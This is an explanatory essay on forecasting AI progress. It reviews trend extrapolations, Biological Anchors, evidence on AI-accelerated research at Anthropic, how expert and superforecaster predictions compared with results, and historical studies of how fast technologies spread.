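The curve turned out to be too low. This S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling can't be much above six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The true figure for Opus 4.6 might have been as low as five hours, but Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards reached four hours at an 80% success rate, and horizons at a 50% success rate are considerably longer.

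The way Ge and colleagues fitted the curve probably contributed to the failure. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counted the same for a model with a one-minute horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon. The last few models therefore determined most of the result. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a given percentage counted the same for every model. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's line, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because each method minimised a different kind of error.

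Their second model treats an AI system's capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They put the turning point for the basic model in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They also proved that if *k* technologies flatten one after another, the percentage growth rate starts in proportion to *k* and drops a step each time one flattens. On this view, exponential growth can last only as long as people keep adding new technologies.

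This model's projections stay close to METR's until July 2026 and then level off. No such plateau seems to have occurred. Anthropic's internal measure of its models was still rising quickly in October, although it doesn't measure the time horizon. But the model is hard to refute, because Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if there were no further breakthroughs, and they could say there has been one. They also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

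Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that every exponential does eventually become an S-curve, but that this doesn't tell us when. He points out that the United Nations repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates in several countries would level off, and that official energy forecasters kept making the same mistake about solar power. These cases are hand-picked, and Alexander also gives an example of a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine to about 3,500 km/h, where it has stayed for half a century.

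Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will change is to understand what drives it. Failing that, he suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. Under that assumption, a trend that has run for *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more. Counting from 2019, AI progress had run for seven years, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within the next two.

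The rule's answer depends on when the trend began. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Epoch AI dates the current, faster trend from early 2024. Counting from then, the rule gave a 50% chance of the trend ending within two years. The rule is a reasonable guard against predicting the end of a trend too soon, but people who agree on all the data can get very different answers by choosing different start dates.

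### Biological Anchors

Another approach is to forecast the inputs to AI and work out the date from them. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 report known as Biological Anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the method and what became of it.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using a weighted average of five guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of the brain. She then forecast the growth of developers' "effective compute", which is the amount of computation they can afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. GPT-3, the leading model of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. She projected that effective compute would reach the required amount in the early 2050s.

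Most of her premises have held up well. AI has improved largely because developers used far more computation, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close for the first few years. Alexander still thinks her predicted date is about twenty years too late, since most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. His verdict is provisional because it compares her forecast with other forecasts, and human-level AI has not arrived.

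Cotra's largest error was in forecasting how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Her main source had measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and found that the amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a broad system than on a narrow test. But later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

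To see how much this matters in a simplified case, suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in training has grown 3.6-fold a year. The second and third rows combine this growth with the two rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (the constant rate that gives Cotra's date) | 33 | 2053 |
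| 4.7-fold (algorithms improve 30% a year) | 18 | 2038 |
| 10.7-fold (algorithms improve 200% a year) | 12 | 2032 |

In this example, algorithms account for only about six of the 21 years between the first and last dates, and computation accounts for much of the rest. Cotra left out the trend towards longer training runs and expected spending to grow more slowly after the mid-2020s.

Cotra started from the wrong growth rate, which in Farmer and Lafond's formula is the error that matters most over long periods. She compounded that rate correctly, so this was not exponential growth bias. It is also not clear that she missed an acceleration, since algorithms at the frontier may have been improving quickly all along while her source measured something slower.

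### AI that speeds up AI research

Biological Anchors had no term for AI helping to build its successors. When the researcher Tom Davidson added one in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model can do more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Researchers call the full version of this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

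Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by 20%. The second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7, and the total never exceeds 60 months, however many generations there are. But if each generation also needs 25% more work than the last, because the easy improvements are gone, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months. Much of the disagreement about an "intelligence explosion" is over which effect is stronger.

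Bottlenecks also weaken the feedback. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data instead of better algorithms.

A simple formula gives a similar answer. If a share *s* of the work becomes *f* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*f*) times as fast. If engineering is 40% of the work and becomes 1.6 times as fast, the whole becomes 1.18 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the whole would be only 1.67 times as fast.

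### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of this feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November after METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

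The index combines many benchmarks into one number. Naam reports that on Epoch AI's public version, each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success has corresponded to a rise of about five points. If Anthropic's version works the same way, the time horizon would now be doubling in about two months instead of four, which means the growth rate itself would have increased.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. By that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI may not have started the acceleration.

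The 1.9 figure has several weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR therefore gave a wider overall estimate of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Naam adds that part of the acceleration visible in public models came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

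In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano present the main challenge to METR's explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. Their finding is partly compatible with METR's, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training compute growing any faster. According to Rodriguez, METR accepted that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but didn't think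 these factors could explain why it lasted.

Outsiders can't check that reasoning, because the public version is missing most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed. The acceleration is well supported, but the 80% share is a judgement by people who saw the data, and Imas and Garicano's analysis is a good reason to treat it as uncertain.

Many forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial one and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had suggested that AI would roughly double the speed of companies' research only when time horizons reached about six months, around early 2028. Todd had concluded in the spring that AI was making researchers noticeably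 more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

These forecasters underestimated a rise in the growth rate, though it isn't clear that Cotra did. They had a reasonable excuse, because outsiders could see only released models. Mowshowitz accepts that those models alone could be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading much harder to defend.

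### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

On 13 November, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

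Erdil was more doubtful in a debate on 27 November. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and 2040 as his median date for full automation. He had argued in 2025 that people underestimate AI by judging it on what it can already do, so he is hardly a sceptic about what it will eventually achieve.

AI's progress in mathematics is good evidence that it can go from weak to outstanding in a field within a few years. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a research idea often takes a large and expensive experiment. METR's index has a similar limitation. But METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant ones, although it was not confident in that conclusion.

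If the best people are still clearly ahead at the end of 2028, Patel's forecast about AI researchers will have been wrong. An intelligence explosion before then would count less against Erdil, who gave it a one-in-five chance.

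## AI capability forecasts checked against results

It is too early to check Patel's and Erdil's forecasts, but the target dates of many older AI forecasts have passed. Since 2022, most groups of forecasters have underestimated progress on capability tests. A few were about right, and the best-known scenario of fast progress was too fast.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

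The institute reports the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. For four of these questions, the table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
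| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That gave the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where lower is better. Both groups did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

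The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the amount captured in 2024, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology.

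Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which assumed that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Even the group's median forecast did no better than the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI scores were changing fast, so the rules' overall success doesn't mean that a trend line would have predicted them.

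### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panelists give a middle forecast and a range. They think the result has a 25% chance of falling below the range and a 25% chance of falling above it.

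Several of the experts' forecasts have already been overtaken, or nearly so.

| Question | When asked | Median expert's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
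| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or gives substantial help | 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, a LEAP panelist who was more optimistic than most, expected 97% in 2030, and AI nearly reached that score more than three years early.

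The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025. A reader noted in a comment under the post that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to solving about two of the 15, and a model that solves five could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Todd reports a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, which makes it less likely that the first result was luck.

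The Millennium Prize forecast was more reasonable than the other two, because an event with a 60% chance of happening by 2040 can easily happen early. Spread evenly, that chance is about 6% a year. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving the event more than an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter giving it less than 30%.

In spring 2026 the panel modestly raised its expectations. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports new answers to an earlier question about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

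The panel also forecast when AI will be able to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave it an 80% chance of arriving this century, as judged by the panel itself, and their median date if it does arrive was 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. In the tournament, the superforecasters had expected less of AI than the experts did, so their earlier date here is a notable change, though the two panels had different members and faced different questions.

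### AI researchers and the Millennium Prize

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth survey, conducted in December 2024. The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can fully take over every occupation |
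|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

It is too early to tell whether these dates are right, but there is reason to distrust them. A machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job, yet in 2024 the researchers put the two milestones 56 years apart. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues discuss the similar gap in earlier surveys but can't fully explain it.

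The wording of the question also made a large difference. In 2023, researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave a combined answer of 17 years. The answers of those asked for the probability at fixed dates implied 34 years. Wording mattered in the Covid experiments too, but we don't yet know which version of the AI question will prove more accurate.

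So far, forecasts have missed by a very wide margin only in mathematics. The 2023 survey asked when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054 in the December 2024 survey.

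OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem less than two years later, so the median forecast was 28 years too late. By October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the first solution was probably not a fluke. Todd had written in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

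The researchers' median for the maths problem was also 12 years later than their date for machines doing every task better than people. Both forecasts could be right, because people hadn't solved these problems either. But the gap suggests that many researchers saw a famous proof as a superhuman feat that AI would manage only after mastering ordinary work. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem.

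The survey also probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who are among the people closest to the newest systems, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a response rate of about 10%.

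Researchers had not always been surprised by fast progress. Grace and colleagues note that, of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers went on to predict later dates for 15 and earlier dates for only three. These revisions reflect changed expectations rather than results, but they suggest that researchers had not generally come to see their earlier forecasts as too cautious.

### Forecasts that were right or too fast

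A group that expected fast progress made much more accurate forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and forecast the best scores AI would have on five benchmarks at the end of that year. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior, and half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
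|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, with 1 as the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (tasks from computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld median fairly close, but that was before the final score rose from 66.3% to 72.6%.

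At the start of 2025, the AI Digest group expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 40% by the end of that year. In August, with about seven more months of evidence, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The group had recently seen the best score jump from 2% to 24% with a single new model, which may have led it to expect more jumps. Its forecast shows that an accurate prediction was possible.

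The forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise by 16 percentage points, but they rose by nine. Some had argued for a large gain because companies were training their models specifically to do well on the benchmark, and because scores usually rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and is unsure why scores didn't get closer to 90%. Flawed questions probably weren't the main cause, since only 5–10% of the benchmark's questions seem to contain errors.

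For Cybench, some forecasters reasoned that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. This second mistake was about companies' incentives and had little to do with how fast AI would improve.

The group's forecasts of risk were also mixed. OpenAI rates the risk its models pose in several areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

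A more aggressive forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

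Those percentages depend on how the graders combine the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that was a worse measure. The time horizon prediction is also ambiguous. Progress was slightly ahead of the main trajectory of the model behind the scenario, but only 66% as fast as the line on the graph they had published, which contained an error. Like the AI Digest group, they predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%.

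Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for judging their own forecast too fast. Progress ran at 75% of the speed they predicted, which is a much smaller error than most forecasters who expected slower progress made. But a scenario that names a year for superintelligence needs the pace to be right, because if developments take a third longer than predicted, the delay adds up over several years.

Company leaders have also tended to predict AI advances too early. Murphy and colleagues note that heads of leading AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would look anything like that. Todd compares 18 months of forecasts and finds that the leaders were mostly a little too early and everybody else too late. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took between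 six and 18. "A little" is generous for some of these forecasts, since 18 months is three times as long as predicted. Todd also based his judgement on memorable statements rather than a count of forecasts.

### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, whose Biological Anchors report had underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, came third among the AI Digest's 421 forecasters. On 14 January 2026 she made new forecasts, including one for the longest time horizon that AI would reach at a 50% success rate by the end of the year.

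In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains how she forecast the horizon AI models would reach by the end of 2026. When she made the forecast, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, and she gave a 60% chance to a result between 15 and 40 hours.

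About three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. That was about half of Cotra's forecast for the end of the year, which was still more than ten months away. By 5 March she thought her forecast of 24 hours was far too low and guessed that the true year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

Because METR's range for the 12-hour figure was so wide, Cotra also looked at individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of the tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a compiler.

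Cotra extended an exponential trend correctly and allowed for a possible speed-up, but she didn't allow for enough. If she had used the doubling time of 131 days that METR later estimated for the period since 2023, her median would have been about 40 hours, at the top of her range. With the 165 days estimated from METR's older set of tasks, it would have been about 27 hours. The size of the error therefore depends partly on which tasks are used to measure the trend.

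It may never be possible to grade Cotra's forecast properly. She had joined METR by then and expected her colleagues to struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the models released later in the year.

### Straight lines, old trends and missed acceleration

At least three mistakes could make forecasts too low. A forecaster might project a straight line, expect growth to return to an older, slower rate, or miss a rise in the growth rate. LEAP's time horizon forecasts help distinguish the first two, because the panelists answered one question about 2026 and another about a longer period.

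When the April 2026 survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR estimates a doubling time of about six and a half months since 2019 and a little over four months since 2023. These estimates are for 50% success, so they are only a guide. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach about 5.8 hours by December. So the experts seem to have expected progress to return to its older rate, or slightly below it. Todd's forecast of six hours was close to the faster trend.

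The Mythos preview that METR added on 8 May, shortly before the survey closed, had almost reached the experts' figure for December. Naam's higher estimate of four hours for the same model would already exceed that figure.

The panelists also predicted when AI would reach eight hours. The table compares their answers with two extrapolations from the experts' forecast for 2026.

| Forecast or projection | AI reaches eight hours |
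|---|---|
| Experts' 2026 forecast, with the same doubling time | September 2027 |
| Experts' 2026 forecast, with the same number of hours added each month | September 2028 |
| Superforecasters' median | 2028 |
| Experts' median | 2030 |
| Public's median | 2037 |

The superforecasters' answer is close to what a straight-line projection would give. The experts' answer is later, which suggests that many of them expected progress to slow down. This inference is tentative because the two medians come from separate questions and may belong to different people. But it is consistent with another answer from 2025, when the average expert gave a 28% chance that by 2030 AI would have improved little beyond its 2025 level.

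Forecasters had reason to expect a slowdown. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies improved slightly more slowly than their past trends over long periods, and progress on SWE-bench Verified did slow in 2025. The mistake was to keep giving the older rate so much weight after a year or more of faster growth. Todd and Cotra both describe doing this, and their accounts are the best direct evidence about any of the three explanations. People's explanations of their own errors aren't always reliable, but both had written down their reasoning beforehand.

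Failing to anticipate acceleration probably matters most for forecasts made in the past year. METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving nearly twice as fast as before surprised even people who expected rapid progress. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI fully automating coding was 2029. By November, he said the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Such a large change in nine months shows how sensitive these dates are to small changes in the estimated rate of progress, and he may have overcorrected.

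Many researchers had noticed that progress was speeding up but didn't expect much from it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 60% said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said the first half. We can't separate the three mistakes in the 2022 tournament, because a probability alone doesn't show what growth rate the forecaster had in mind.

None of the three fits the Millennium Prize forecast well. The researchers had no measured trend in solving famous open problems to extend, which is the kind of case Erdil had warned about.

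### How many surprises were there?

The dozen failed forecasts here are not independent evidence that people nearly always underestimate AI, because the same few advances raised most of these scores at once. Epoch AI notes that results on its five benchmarks tend to rise together.

How strongly the tournament's four AI results count against the forecasters depends on whether those results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If the results always came together, the chance of all four could have been as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. A 1 in 32,000 result would be nearly conclusive evidence of a bad forecasting method, but a group that makes many forecasts should expect a 2.3% result now and then.

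The record contains between one and four surprises. It seems fair to count at least two, because language models improved quickly after 2022 and reasoning models sped up progress again from 2024. Later forecasters could also learn from the first, yet they still underestimated the pace. Even so, two surprises in four years are too few to establish a permanent bias, and the same people were too optimistic about hydrogen.

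**Forecasts that resolve early are a biased sample.** If an expert predicts that AI will score 75% by 2030, the forecast can be proved wrong in 2026 only if AI reaches that score sooner. Forecasts that expect too much progress by 2030 or 2054 can't be proved wrong until those dates. Forecasts whose dates have passed are the fairest evidence, and their record is more mixed. The 2022 tournament predicted much slower AI progress than occurred, the AI Digest group was close overall, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The LEAP and AI Impacts misses are real, but underestimates like these would show up first even if the forecasters had no overall bias.

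Graders also tend to use whatever is easy to score. RE-Bench was meant to track AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research with millions of lines of code. Mathematics and programming are also easy to score, which makes it easier for companies to train models on them. Progress in those fields may have been faster than in work that is hard to score.

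Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks doesn't seem to show who is right about bigger questions either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risks.

The AI Impacts survey would allow a broader test, because the unsolved maths problem was only one of 39 tasks. Others included folding laundry as well as a shop worker, wiring a new house and building any Lego set from its instructions. In 2023 researchers thought all but six of the tasks were more likely than not to be feasible within ten years, so graders could check most of the list by 2033. The researchers' forecast for the maths problem was 28 years too late, but their forecast for laundry will have been too early if robots still can't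 fold it as well as a shop worker by then.

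## Why use lags behind invention

A forecaster can know how capable a technology will become and still not know how soon people will use it. Electric motors could drive factory machines in the 1880s, but in 1899 they supplied less than 5% of the power for machinery in American factories. Studies of diffusion have found long delays for most major technologies, with several causes.

### Hybrid corn

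Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how quickly American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines of corn and which yields more than ordinary seed. Almost everywhere, hybrid seed's share of the corn land followed an S-curve. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each state and to smaller districts:

share = *K*/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *b* sets the speed and *a* sets the starting date. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*b* years. Iowa farmers took about four years in the late 1930s, so *b* was about 1.1 there. Alabama farmers did not start until about a decade later.

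Alabama's farmers adopted hybrid corn later than Iowa's partly because suitable seed reached them later. A hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in the South, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area, and seed companies went to the most profitable markets first. Once suitable seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where it raised their profits more.

Sociologists objected that profit only partly explained when farmers adopted hybrid seed. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross had interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities for a 1943 study and found that most had heard of the seed years before they planted it. Many waited to see how it worked for their neighbours. The two explanations are compatible, since profit can explain why one region adopted the seed before another, while caution explains which farmers within a region adopted it first.

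Everett Rogers, another rural sociologist, sorted adopters into five groups in his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). The earliest 2.5% are innovators, followed by early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). The percentages come from Rogers's assumption that adoption dates form a bell curve, which he cut at whole standard deviations from the average. If farmers adopt after ten years on average, with a standard deviation of three years, innovators are those who adopt within four years and laggards those who take more than 13. Forecasters therefore can't be sure who belongs to which group until diffusion is nearly over, and people who never adopt aren't in any group.

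### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass put waiting and copying into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). If *F* is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought a product, then

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

The second bracket is the share of people who haven't bought yet, and the first is their chance of buying in a given year. That chance has a fixed part, *p*, for people who buy regardless of what others do, perhaps because of an advertisement, and a part that grows as more people own the product. The growing part also depends on *q*, the strength of imitation.

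With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, diffusion goes like this:

| Years since launch | Share who have adopted | Yearly chance for those who haven't | New adopters per year, as a share of all eventual buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 23% | 12% | 9% |
| 6 | 44% | 20% | 11% |
| 8 | 65% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 81% | 34% | 6% |
| 15 | 97% | 40% | 1% |

New adoption peaks because the chance of buying keeps rising while the number of people who haven't yet bought keeps falling. The peak comes after ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) years, which is ln(12.67)/0.41, or about 6.2 years. Without imitation, it would take 23 years for half of the buyers to adopt, instead of six and a half.

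When *p* is small, adoption stays low for a long time before it takes off. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports averages for developed countries of about 0.001 for *p* and 0.51 for *q*. With those values, only 2% of eventual buyers have adopted after five years, and new adoptions peak after about 12 years.

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and date of peak sales well. But he used historical data, and a forecaster at the start of a product's life has much less data to work with. The two hypothetical products below have almost the same sales for three years.

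| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual buyers | 1 million | 3 million |
| *p* and *q* | 0.03 and 0.38 | 0.01 and 0.36 |
| Total sales after one year | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Total sales after three years | 150,000 | 156,000 |
| Total sales after ten years | 813,000 | 1.55 million |
| Peak | 6.2 years | 9.7 years |

No company could use three years of ordinary sales figures to tell these apart, because random variation would easily hide a 4% difference. The model describes the spread of products very well, but a forecaster who uses it early has to estimate the number of eventual buyers from something other than sales.

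### Electric motors in American factories

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers seemed to do so little for productivity. David (1990) answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900. Thomas Edison had started selling electric power in 1882, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light. Electricity took about two more decades to reach half of homes and provide half of factory power.

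Factories previously ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, friction wasted between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s, many factories switched to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

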